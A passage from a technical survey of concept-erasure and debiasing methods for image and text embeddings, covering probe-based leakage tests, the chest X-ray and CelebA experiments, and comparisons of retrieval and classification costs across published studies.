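A better test scores the linear probe on new pictures. In the CelebA experiment, these probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder. Sampling error can explain a small excess over 0.5. The eraser removes the difference between the groups' averages in its own sample, which is never quite the difference in the population. For embeddings with d coordinates and a fitting sample of n pictures, of which a share p has the attribute, He and colleagues give a rough upper estimate of what a linear probe can achieve with the remainder:

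$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2\,n\,p(1-p)}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 coordinates and groups of equal size, the estimate is 0.65 for 10,000 pictures and 0.55 for 100,000. An eraser fitted on a small labelled sample is therefore likely to leave some linear leakage on new pictures, even if it is guaranteed to leave none on the sample.

Linear probes are common in work on CLIP. *IsoAct* (2026), for example, uses them to measure how much age, gender and race information remains in edited image embeddings, but they can miss most of this information. When He and colleagues tested the same embeddings with a small neural network instead of a linear probe, the average score on new pictures rose to between 0.863 and 0.903.

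A neural network can sometimes recover gender when a linear classifier cannot, as an invented example with two coordinates shows. Male doctors lie at (1, 1), male nurses at (−1, −1), female doctors at (1, −1) and female nurses at (−1, 1), with equal numbers of each. Men and women both average (0, 0), so the data are linearly guarded. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman, and a neural network can learn to compute it.

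A single failed nonlinear probe is weak evidence too, since the two nonlinear classifiers tried after INLP gave opposite results. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) therefore trains several nonlinear probes and reports the highest accuracy. On this measure, the best of the earlier erasers it tested left accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the setup and whether the data were biographies or tweets. Chance here means the accuracy of always guessing the larger group, which can be well above 50%.

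Accuracy also doesn't show how hard it was to extract the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) adds a measure of this, minimum description length, which is higher when a probe needs more data or must be more complex to do well. On biographies, LEACE raised it from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, while the accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe fell only from 99.4% to 98.6%. Gender had become harder to extract, but a determined user would still recover it.

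The fourth test looks for conditional leakage, that is, for the attribute among items with the same task label. In the invented example, a linear probe that sees only doctors can read gender directly from the second coordinate. He and colleagues compute an AUROC within each task class and then average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{cond}}=\sum_{w\in\{0,1\}}v_w\,\text{AUROC}(s;Z\mid W=w),\qquad v_w=\frac{n_{w1}n_{w0}}{\sum_u n_{u1}n_{u0}}$$

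Here s is the probe's score, W the task label, Z the attribute and $n_{wz}$ the number of test pictures with task label w and attribute value z. The average weights each class by its number of comparisons. They also recommend looking at each class separately, since the average can hide a class in which the probe does well.

On CelebA, the conditional scores after LEACE ranged from 0.860 to 0.900. CLIP had the highest score and retained 96% of the conditional leakage (the excess over 0.5) found in its unedited embeddings. Most of this remaining leakage was nonlinear, since a linear probe that was also given the task label reached only 0.579 for CLIP. The conditional scores are close to those for the whole collection because task and attribute are only weakly associated in most of the 85 pairs.

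The CelebA results are better evidence about LEACE than about demographic attributes. Most pairs involve erasing labels such as earrings, eyeglasses or hair colour, and only a handful involve erasing gender or age. CLIP's vectors also came from the layer before the projection into the shared image-text space. The vectors used for search are produced by linearly mapping these to fewer coordinates. That step can discard information, so the search vectors might leak less, though the experiment doesn't show how much less.

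### Information that returns through a later classifier

Edited embeddings often go into another linear classifier, for example one that predicts occupations. The predicted occupations can reveal gender even when no linear probe can find it in the embeddings. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that, under certain conditions, this can't happen if the classifier has only two classes, but that with more classes the predictions can reveal gender completely.

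Each class score is linear in the embedding, so a linear probe can't learn more from the scores than from the embedding itself. But picking the class with the highest score is a nonlinear step. In the four-cluster example, four classes with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) would give each cluster its own label, and anyone who sees the labels could work out everyone's gender.

Zero-shot classification with CLIP has the same form, because an image's cosine similarities to the class prompts are linear scores all divided by the length of the image embedding. Applying LEACE to the image embeddings therefore doesn't ensure that CLIP assigns each of 42 occupations to men and women at equal rates.

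Suppose that men and women are equally common and that no linear rule can guess gender with an accuracy above ½ + ε. Then a two-class linear classifier has a demographic parity gap of at most 2ε, where the gap is the difference between the rates at which it gives a label to men and to women. This is because the label can itself be used to guess gender, with an accuracy of ½ plus half the gap. For example, if the best linear rule is right 52% of the time, the gap is at most 4 percentage points.

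LEACE does not guarantee the condition this limit requires, because its guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. In the four-cluster example, the rule "male if the coordinates add up to more than 1" is linear and gets three of the four clusters right. A classifier trained with the logistic loss would never learn this rule, but one trained for another purpose might.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested how much of a removed attribute can be recovered in practice. They took short online biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset with gender and profession labels, and turned them into vectors with the language model BERT. They then removed gender from the vectors with a projection trained against a linear probe, and trained two linear classifiers to recover it. The first assigned each biography one of K labels, and the second predicted gender from that label alone. With K between four and eight, the pair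 recovered almost all the gender information.

This is a worst case, because the first classifier's only purpose was to reveal gender. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished two professions leaked much less across the 15 pairs tested. An auditor can measure the risk directly by checking how well the final predictions, not just the embeddings, reveal the group.

### Why an edit can't pass both overall and within classes

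Conditional leakage is hardest to avoid when the attribute and the task are associated. He et al. prove that, in this case, no edit can achieve linear guardedness both overall and within every task class without also destroying the linear signal for the task.

The proof is short. Let β measure the association, as the difference between the groups in how common the positive task label is:

$$\beta=P(W=1\mid Z=1)-P(W=1\mid Z=0)$$

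Take any score s that is linear in the edited embeddings. If the embeddings are guarded within each task class, the average score depends only on the task label. Call it $g_1$ for positive examples and $g_0$ for negative ones. The groups' overall averages then differ by

$$\mathbb E[s\mid Z=1]-\mathbb E[s\mid Z=0]=\beta\,(g_1-g_0)$$

Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, so the score no longer separates the average positive example from the average negative one.

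Suppose a collection contains only doctors and nurses, and 70% of the men and 30% of the women are doctors, so β is 0.4. A score that averages 1 for doctors and 0 for nurses, whatever their gender, averages 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women. LEACE has to close that gap. If doctors and nurses of the same gender stay 1 apart, every man's score must fall by 0.4 relative to the women's. Male doctors then average 0.4 lower than female doctors, so the score now reveals gender among doctors, which it did not before.

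The shift also makes the score worse at its task. Male doctors now average only 0.6 more than female nurses, while female doctors average 1.4 more than male nurses. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and Δ is the distance between doctors and nurses of the same gender in standard deviations, the AUROCs for these two comparisons are

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1+\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

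If the AUROC within each gender is 0.90, it is 0.78 for comparisons of male doctors with female nurses and 0.96 for comparisons of female doctors with male nurses. The first kind is more common in this collection, so with equal numbers of men and women the overall AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

On CelebA, 76% to 80% of what linear task probes lost came from comparisons across attribute groups. This part of the loss averaged 0.011 to 0.014 over all pairs, but 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. Neural networks lost almost nothing. A prediction based only on unedited embeddings was off by about 0.003 on average, so the owner of a collection can estimate the loss for linear classifiers before erasing anything.

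SPLINCE keeps the linear task signal by design, so it must also leave linear conditional leakage whenever β is not zero. Even after perfect nonlinear erasure, when the edited embeddings are fully independent of the attribute, they must reveal it within at least one task class if they still contain information about an associated task.

LEACE can leave conditional leakage even when β is zero. For two groups it removes a single direction, but male and female doctors may differ along one direction and male and female nurses along another.

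### A collection of chest X-rays

The second experiment by He and colleagues is closer to a real release of embeddings, and the association between the attribute and the diagnosis is much stronger. It used CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals invasive treatment. A pneumothorax is visible in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without, so β is 0.77. The main encoder was RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

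Anyone who knows the diagnosis can already make a good guess about the tube. Using the diagnosis alone as the score gives an AUROC of

$$\frac12+\frac{|\beta|}{2}=0.886$$

Embeddings can add information about the tube beyond the diagnosis even when a probe for the tube scores below this value. After LEACE, the best probe scored 0.804 and the linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, so the embeddings passed both audits. A probe within diagnosis classes still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

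| AUROC | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, whole collection | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within diagnosis classes | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The comparison with 0.886 fails because most pairs of X-rays in which only one shows a tube also differ in diagnosis. LEACE makes these pairs harder to rank, which lowers the overall score even if the probe still works well among patients with the same diagnosis. We therefore can't conclude from a score below 0.886 whether the embeddings reveal more about the tube than the diagnosis does, though a score above it would have proved that they do.

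LEACE also hurt linear classifiers, whose AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Before the edit, a pneumothorax was easier to detect in patients with a tube than in patients without one. Afterwards it was harder, as expected from the shift in the doctor example. A neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021, so LEACE had mostly made the diagnosis harder for linear classifiers to detect rather than removing the information.

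The same thing happened with BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model for medical images. The linear task probe's score fell by 0.170, while a neural network still detected the tube within diagnosis classes with an AUROC of 0.731.

These results come from one pair of labels in one hospital's data. Each test set had only 34 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax, so the results for that class are much less certain than the rest.

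### Erasing within task classes

The third column of the table shows the alternative that He and colleagues propose, task-conditional LEACE. It starts from the covariance between the embeddings and the attribute, which has three parts:

$$\Sigma_{XZ}=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

Here $c_w$ is the covariance within task class w, $\mu_w$ the average embedding of that class, $\rho_w$ the share of the class with the attribute, and q the share of positive task labels. The last part is present only because task and attribute are associated, and it points along the direction that separates the task classes. LEACE removes the sum of all three parts. The task-conditional version removes $c_0$ and $c_1$ separately and leaves the last part alone, so it achieves guardedness within each class but not overall.

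The formula is otherwise the same as LEACE's, with these two vectors as the columns to erase, and the edit is again the smallest that meets its condition. Fitting it requires pictures with both labels. After that, the same map applies to every embedding, so new pictures don't need a task label.

On the X-rays, the task-conditional edit recovered 76% of the performance the linear task probe had lost, with almost the same conditional leakage as LEACE (0.767 against 0.771). An audit of the whole collection would have wrongly ranked LEACE ahead, because the tube was easier to detect overall after the task-conditional edit (0.857) than after LEACE (0.804). That difference comes from information about the tube that could be inferred from the diagnosis alone.

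The new guarantee, like the old one, covers only linear probes and only the data used for fitting. On new patients, a linear probe within diagnosis classes did slightly better after the task-conditional edit (0.624) than after LEACE (0.606), probably because the eraser's direction in 768 coordinates was estimated from only about 100 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax.

When the researchers fitted the eraser on the same embeddings they released, linear probe scores fell to 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis classes, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. This comparison separates the leakage that LEACE leaves by design from sampling error. A neural network still reached 0.655 after the task-conditional edit.

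An older method made the attribute easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. It regresses the embeddings on the attribute and subtracts the fitted part, which shifts each image's embedding according to that image's attribute label. The shift includes the part of the group difference that is due to diagnosis, so it overcorrects among patients with the same diagnosis and pushes the groups apart. For BiomedCLIP, a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within diagnosis classes rose from 0.803 to 0.946 after the edit.

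The case for task-conditional erasure is weaker on CelebA. In the third of task-attribute pairs with the strongest association, it removed about two thirds of the loss from comparisons across groups. In the third with the weakest association, it slightly increased this loss, perhaps because it removes two directions where LEACE removes one. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement missed the significance threshold that He and colleagues had set in advance, with adjusted p-values of 0.056 to 0.109. The method is therefore hardly worth using unless task and attribute are strongly associated, as gender and some occupations are.

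### What nonlinear erasure costs

Stopping nonlinear probes requires more than equal averages. The groups' entire distributions have to match. Saillenfest and Lemberger train an orthogonal projection, LEOPARD, to minimise a measure of the difference between two distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are embeddings from one group, y and y′ are embeddings from the other, and k is a similarity that decreases with distance. The measure is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. In the version that worked best, LEACE first equalises the two groups' averages, and LEOPARD then works on what remains.

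The method was tested on vectors for about 22,000 words that lean male, lean female or are neutral. A neural network was used to distinguish male-leaning from female-leaning words, with chance accuracy at 50%. Two measures tracked what else had changed. The first compared the cosine similarities of 196 word pairs with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The second counted how many of each word's neighbours, defined as the nearest half of the vocabulary, stayed the same. FaRM and KRaM, the two older methods in the table, train neural networks to spread out the embeddings within each group.

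| Edit | Gender accuracy | Correlation with human ratings | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.70 | 100% |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 0.69 | 94% |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.57 | 67% |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 | 62% |
| LEOPARD, 75 of 300 dimensions | 57.3% | 0.45 | 75% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 125 of 300 dimensions | 51.8% | 0.64 | 76% |

LEACE changed the vectors little and barely hid gender. FaRM and KRaM brought gender-prediction accuracy close to chance, but the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.70 to between 0.56 and 0.58, whether or not LEACE was applied first. The neighbour figures make the damage look smaller than it is, because a random rearrangement would still keep 50% of neighbours.

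LEACE followed by LEOPARD (last row) hid gender at least as well and kept the correlation at 0.64, so part of this loss was due to the method. The combined edit is purely linear, which shows that a projection can hide gender from a nonlinear probe if it removes enough dimensions (here, 175). With only 196 word pairs, small differences such as 0.57 against 0.58 are not meaningful. The probes were also fairly weak, with at most 20 training iterations, so stronger ones might have detected more gender information.

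How much other information is lost also depends on the attribute removed. On tweets labeled for sentiment and for African-American or Standard American English, FaRM and KRaM cut a dialect probe's accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. On the biographies, KRaM cut gender accuracy from 99.4% to 56.4%, but profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 51.4%. LEACE with LEOPARD cut gender accuracy to 55.9% and left profession accuracy at 65.5%.

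One likely reason is that profession and gender are associated in the biographies, while Saillenfest and Lemberger used a balanced set of tweets. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were associated by selecting tweets so that, for instance, 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. The stronger they made the imbalance, the more sentiment accuracy fell when they hid the dialect.

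Their own method, Obliviator, retrains the embeddings in small steps to lower another measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(KHLH)$$

K contains the similarities between all n embeddings, L contains the similarities between their group labels, and H subtracts the averages. With a suitable similarity function, the population value is zero only if embeddings and labels are independent. Earlier methods based on such similarities block only probes that are linear in the space the similarity function defines, and other nonlinear probes can still recover the attribute.

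The small steps let Akbari and colleagues record how much task accuracy fell with each reduction in leakage. The loss depended on the model. With embeddings from DeepSeek's language model, and with profession labels available to the eraser, profession accuracy had fallen only mildly by the time gender prediction reached chance. With BERT, it fell more. They conclude that the trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles gender and profession, and not necessarily a link between the two in the world.

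A newer method lowers the price further. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress each embedding x into a code z, and another to rebuild x from z and the group label c. The loss is

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(z,c)$$

where x̂ is the rebuilt embedding. Since the second network receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and the penalty pushes it out. On BERT's embeddings of the biographies, with gender accuracy at about 56%, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Obliviator kept 56% without profession labels and 61% with them.

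These tests all used text embeddings from language models or word vectors, so erasure may do more or less damage to CLIP embeddings. Simai and colleagues prove that their code loses only the attribute if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute. But the proof also assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of the attribute, and profession isn't independent of gender. They acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation can't both be achieved without this assumption, although small violations did little damage in their simulation.

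For embeddings that must withstand nonlinear probes within task classes, He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure that targets each class or protection outside the embeddings, such as access restrictions and data use agreements. They leave the erasure method to others to develop.

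## Measuring the cost in retrieval and zero-shot classification

Probes show whether an edit removed enough, but checking whether it removed too much requires running the tasks people use the embeddings for, such as searching for a particular photograph. Published estimates of the loss range from nothing to more than nine points of Recall@5, and estimates for the same edit can differ by several points. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

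### Setting up the comparison

Evaluations should test the edited and unedited models with the same queries on the same photographs, and should measure bias and usefulness on the same collection. If they measure usefulness on a different collection, it may be too easy to reveal what the edit damaged.

Many studies use FairFace, but it cannot meet this condition. It has no captions, so no query has a correct image and Recall@K is undefined. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, calibrated projection halved gender MaxSkew on FairFace for a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, from 0.206 to 0.102. For the larger ViT-L/14, calibrated projection reduced MaxSkew only from 0.206 to 0.200, and plain projection raised it to 0.349. These figures don't measure whether search still worked on either model.

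Zhang and colleagues tested calibrated projection for gender on four CLIP models and also measured accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by about three points on the two smallest models, 2.3 points on ViT-L/14 and 0.4 points on the largest. On ViT-L/14, FairFace skew also rose slightly, from 0.185 to 0.191, so the edit lowered accuracy without reducing skew. ImageNet has almost no classes for people, however, so accuracy on it is weak evidence of how the edit affects searches for people.

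Many captions in Flickr30K and COCO mention gender. Lian and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues replace the gendered words with neutral ones before searching. Without this step, a search for "a woman on a bicycle" would correctly return women but count as biased. Recall@K then covers only neutral queries, so it misses any damage to queries that mention gender. Such damage was severe for some edits in the image-generation tests.

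Small losses also need an error estimate. Suppose that, after the edit, the correct image drops out of the top K for b queries and enters it for c others. With n queries, the loss and its approximate standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If 24 of 1,000 queries no longer retrieve their image and 20 newly retrieve it, the loss is 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.66, so it could easily be chance. For measures without such a formula, one can draw queries at random with replacement, score both models on the same draw, and repeat this many times to see how much the difference varies. Lian and colleagues resample their evaluation sets, and Zhao and colleagues average ten runs for retrieval. Both report an error for each method but none for the differences between methods, so differences of less than a point are hard to judge.

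The range of MaxSkew depends on how many results researchers count. Lian and colleagues count the top 1,000 results from a COCO collection of at most 1,368 photographs. Even if a search ranked every member of one group first, that group's share could grow by at most a factor of 1.368, so MaxSkew can't exceed ln 1.368 = 0.31.

Zhao and colleagues measure skew in the top 100 of 1,000 photographs, where chance matters more. If the collection has equal numbers of men and women, a ranking that ignores gender will typically put about 54 of one and 46 of the other in the top 100. They use the absolute value of the logarithm, so this split gives a skew of about 0.08.

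### Retrieval with a large CLIP model

Lian and colleagues compared seven edits on CLIP ViT-L/14. The Flickr30K test covers gender, and the COCO test covers the four combinations of gender and skin tone.

| Edit | Flickr30K Recall@5 | Flickr30K MaxSkew | COCO Recall@5 | COCO MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 0.203 | 83.8% | 0.134 |
| Plain projection | 84.4% | 0.141 | 74.5% | 0.136 |
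| Calibrated projection | 85.3% | 0.143 | 75.2% | 0.138 |
| SFID | 86.8% | 0.136 | 77.4% | 0.132 |
| Adversarial prompts | 87.2% | 0.129 | 77.2% | 0.128 |
| FairerCLIP | 87.9% | 0.122 | 76.8% | 0.102 |
| CLIP-clip | 87.7% | 0.117 | 76.1% | 0.099 |
| Lian and colleagues | 90.4% | 0.118 | 81.1% | 0.101 |

On Flickr30K, plain projection reduced skew by about 30%, but the correct photograph dropped out of the top five for a net one query in 15. On COCO, it lowered Recall@5 by 9.3 points and didn't reduce skew. The COCO version removes the span of four group prompts instead of two, including whatever those prompts share, which may explain part of the larger loss. But every edit in the table lowered recall more on COCO than on Flickr30K, so the dataset must matter too.

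The edit by Lian and colleagues lost 0.6 points on Flickr30K and 2.7 on COCO, and its skew was close to the lowest on both. This fits their argument that plain projection deletes content along with the attribute. However, unlike plain projection, their edit uses only the differences between group prompts, removes only part of the component along them, averages several phrasings, and changes the image embeddings as well. Their comparison doesn't include a full projection along the differences, which would have helped to separate the effects of these changes.

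Plain projection did reduce skew on COCO for another CLIP model, ResNet-50, which has an older type of image encoder. Skew fell from 0.133 to 0.112, but Recall@5 also fell, from 71.4% to 64.2%. On Flickr30K, the edit by Lian and colleagues lowered this model's score by 1.9 points, and the other six edits lowered it by 3.2 to 3.6 points.

Some of the paper's results for BLIP can't be right. For plain projection on Flickr30K, the paper gives a Recall@5 of 90.7% and a Recall@10 of 88.1%. Any image in the top five is also in the top ten, so Recall@10 can't be lower than Recall@5. The rows for calibrated projection and CLIP-clip have the same problem.

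### Classification in the same study

For zero-shot classification, Lian and colleagues tested ViT-L/14 on recognising blond hair in CelebA and occupations in FACET. They measured usefulness by F1 score, averaged over occupations for FACET (macro F1). The gap in the table is the largest equal-opportunity gap in any class. RoboShot is an earlier edit that also needs no labelled pictures.

| Edit | CelebA F1 | CelebA gap | FACET macro F1 | FACET gap |
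|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 45.0 | 70.8 | 49.8 |
| Plain projection | 49.3 | 42.1 | 68.6 | 50.2 |
| Calibrated projection | 50.1 | 42.4 | 69.3 | 50.4 |
| SFID | 52.8 | 41.6 | 69.2 | 49.8 |
| FairerCLIP | 53.1 | 41.4 | 69.8 | 50.1 |
| RoboShot | 52.3 | 40.0 | 69.3 | 47.3 |
| Lian and colleagues | 56.5 | 40.1 | 70.7 | 47.5 |

The losses on FACET are small, but so are the benefits. The best method, RoboShot, narrowed the widest gap by only 5%, and both projections widened it slightly. Lian and colleagues dropped every occupation with fewer than 1,000 pictures, which left 18 of FACET's 52 occupations and excluded both doctors and nurses.

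Most of the edits reduced performance much more on ResNet-50. Macro F1 on FACET fell from 59.2 to between 47.8 and 50.8 for every edit except the one by Lian and colleagues, which scored 58.6. The widest gap fell from 48.9 points to 45.6 at best. The loss of eight to eleven points compares with about two on the larger model, so testing only the larger model would have greatly underestimated it.

An edit can also improve classification. Lian and colleagues' method raised F1 on CelebA by 2.5 points, and even plain projection raised it from 46.9 to 48.2 on BLIP. This is plausible for hair colour, where gender is a misleading cue and a classifier may do better without it.

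### Smaller losses in another set of tests

The losses are much smaller in the retrieval tests of Zhao and colleagues, who compared their subspace projection, SPD, with four older edits. They used 1,000 Flickr30K photographs with neutral captions, and tested two CLIP models and XVLM, a vision-language model that finds the right photograph more often. Each cell gives Recall@5, followed by the skew in the top 100.

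| Edit | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | XVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% / 0.188 | 83.1% / 0.172 | 96.7% / 0.236 |
| DeAR | 81.6% / 0.182 | 83.3% / 0.139 | 96.0% / 0.207 |
| CLIP-clip | 81.0% / 0.154 | 81.8% / 0.092 | 94.8% / 0.221 |
| Text projection | 81.8% / 0.203 | 82.7% / 0.150 | 96.0% / 0.236 |
| SFID | 80.9% / 0.141 | 82.7% / 0.074 | 95.7% / 0.203 |
| SPD | 81.4% / 0.118 | 83.5% / 0.070 | 96.1% / 0.186 |

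Only CLIP-clip lost more than a point of Recall@5. SPD lost at most 0.6 points and had the lowest skew on all three models.

Recall@5 understates the damage to XVLM's retrieval. The unedited model puts the right photograph in the top five for 97% of queries, so an edit can push it from first place to third without affecting the score. Recall@1 fell from 80.8% to 79.1% with SPD, 78.0% with SFID and 76.0% with CLIP-clip.

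Every row except SPD's matches the results in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, which introduced SFID, down to the standard deviations, so the two papers are not independent evidence about the older edits. Zhao and colleagues describe the text projection row as the learned prompts of Berg and colleagues, while the earlier paper describes it as the projection from *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. The earlier description is more likely to be right because the figures first appeared in that paper.

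The skew scores are less certain than they look, because each one seems to come from a single list of results. In an ablation on XVLM, the SFID paper reports a skew of 0.4463 without the edit, and 0.2231, 0.0619 and 0.0408 with different versions of it. These numbers equal −ln 0.64, −ln 0.80, −ln 0.94 and −ln 0.96, which are exactly the values that a list of 100 results gives if it contains 32, 40, 47 or 48 people of the less common gender. An average over hundreds of captions would almost never produce these values.

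That would also explain the large standard deviations. On ViT-B/32, for example, SPD has a skew of 0.070 (standard deviation 0.057) and SFID has a skew of 0.074. A ranking that ignored gender would get about the same skew by chance, so the difference between the two isn't evidence that SPD is better.

The classification tests used all 52 FACET occupations. SPD lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on ResNet-50, 0.9 on ViT-B/32 and 1.4 on XVLM. On each model, the average gap between men and women was between 11 and 12 points before SPD and just under 10 after.

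Both papers define this gap with the formula for demographic parity, but their figures are too large to have come from it. Each group's prediction rates add up to 100%, so the average difference over 52 occupations can be at most 2/52, or 3.8 points. The figures must be gaps in recall, the share of people in an occupation whom the model classifies correctly. The SFID paper's text also describes them this way.

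### How many directions to remove

SPD lets the user choose how many directions to remove. Zhao and colleagues tested five settings on Flickr30K with CLIP ResNet-50.

| Directions removed | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Skew in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2% | 81.7% | 0.188 |
| 1 | 57.1% | 81.6% | 0.161 |
| 3 | 57.0% | 81.7% | 0.153 |
| 5 | 57.0% | 81.4% | 0.118 |
| 7 | 55.5% | 80.8% | 0.117 |
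| 10 | 55.3% | 80.6% | 0.117 |

They chose five. Up to that point recall hardly changes, and beyond it Recall@1 drops by about 1.5 points while skew stays the same.

The evidence for choosing exactly five is weaker than it looks in the table. The skew scores have standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.10 over ten runs, so each average has a standard error of about 0.03, and the fall from 0.153 to 0.118 could be due to chance. The test also used the same dataset and model as one of the main retrieval results. Anyone adopting the method should choose the number using one set of captions and measure the loss on another.

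The best number of directions to remove also depends on how the embeddings will be used. On ViT-B/32, a linear probe predicted gender with 94.7% accuracy before the edit, 92.9% after Zhao and colleagues removed one direction, 67.7% after five and 59.3% after ten. A search service has little reason to remove more than five if doing so doesn't reduce skew further. A company that wants to share stored embeddings without revealing gender may accept the extra loss of recall, although the probe still performs above chance after ten directions are removed.

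### Why the same edit costs 0.4 points in one study and 4.2 in another

On Flickr30K, SFID lowered Recall@5 by 4.2 points in tests by Lian and colleagues and by 0.4 points in results that Zhao and colleagues report. The first figure is for ViT-L/14 and the second for the smaller ViT-B/32, but the choice of model can explain only a small part of the difference. Both papers also give results for ResNet-50, and there SFID lowered recall by 3.6 points in one and 0.8 in the other.

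The captions don't explain it either, because both papers made them neutral. The papers measured skew at different depths, the top 1,000 results in one and the top 100 in the other. This makes their skew scores impossible to compare, but it doesn't explain the gap in recall, because the depth used for skew can't affect recall.

The photographs are a more likely cause. Lian and colleagues used their 3,079 single-person image-text pairs, while *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* used 1,000 photographs with equal numbers of men and women. A larger collection of single-person pictures should contain more near matches, so a small change to the embeddings can more easily push the right picture out of the top five.

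The settings may also differ. The SFID paper replaces 50 coordinates, but its published code defaults to 100, according to Zhao and colleagues. If Lian and colleagues used the default, they replaced twice as many coordinates as the paper did.

Results vary even within the SFID paper. For XVLM, SFID lowered Recall@1 by 2.8 points and Recall@5 by 1.0 in the main results, but by 7.6 and 3.1 points in the ablation. The ablation also shows that the replacement values matter. Replacing the selected coordinates with neutral averages lowered accuracy on FACET from 55.7% to 53.7%, while random noise lowered it to 42.9%. Zeros lowered it only to 54.7%, but recall and skew were both worse than with the averages.

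Results for other edits vary just as much. Lian and colleagues found that calibrated projection on ViT-L/14 lowered Recall@5 on Flickr30K by 5.7 points, while Zhang and colleagues measured 87.2% both before and after the edit.

How much ImageNet accuracy CLIP-clip loses depends on the photographs used to choose which coordinates it removes. For gender on ViT-B/32, accuracy fell by 3.8 points when the labels came from FairFace and by 1.2 points when they came from UTKFace.

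A measured loss of recall applies only to one edit with particular settings, on one model and one collection. Comparisons within a study are still useful, but someone who runs a photo archive has to measure the loss on that archive rather than take it from a published table.

Zhang and colleagues propose a single score, ABLE, to make the trade-off easier to compare. It is the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and a number that falls as skew rises:

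$$\text{ABLE}=\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{accuracy}}+\dfrac{1}{e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}}}$$

Unedited ViT-L/14 has an accuracy of 75.6% and a gender skew of 0.185, which give an ABLE of 79.1%. Near these values, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy raises ABLE as much as a 0.015 reduction in skew. The formula sets this trade-off, which changes with the starting values and may not match the user's priorities.

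Methods with similar ABLE scores can make different trade-offs between accuracy and skew. When Zhang and colleagues removed age from ViT-L/14, calibrated projection and their own method both scored 64.3%, but calibrated projection had lower skew (0.564 against 0.579) and their method had higher accuracy (75.3% against 74.0%). Reporting the two measures separately lets readers decide which matters more. ABLE also takes accuracy from ImageNet and skew from a face dataset, so it doesn't show whether searches for people remain accurate.

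### How averages hide a loss for one group

An edit can raise average accuracy while making the model much worse for some people. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* reports an example for hair colour on CelebA with CLIP ResNet-50.

| Edit | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 75.9% |
| Plain projection | 86.4% | 61.4% |
| Calibration without projection | 84.7% | 81.6% |
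| Calibrated projection | 84.4% | 82.2% |

Plain projection has the highest average accuracy of the four but by far the lowest worst-group accuracy, 14.5 points below the unedited model.

This can happen because the average weights each combination of hair colour and gender by its number of photographs. If the worst combination made up 1% of the collection, a 14.5-point fall there would lower the average by only 0.15 points. A 4.3-point gain on all the other photographs would be enough to produce the reported rise.

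On this dataset, calibration alone achieved almost all of the improvement in worst-group accuracy, so the projection step added little. But the calibration pairs include hair colours as well as genders, so this edit, like FairerCLIP, requires knowing the classes in advance.

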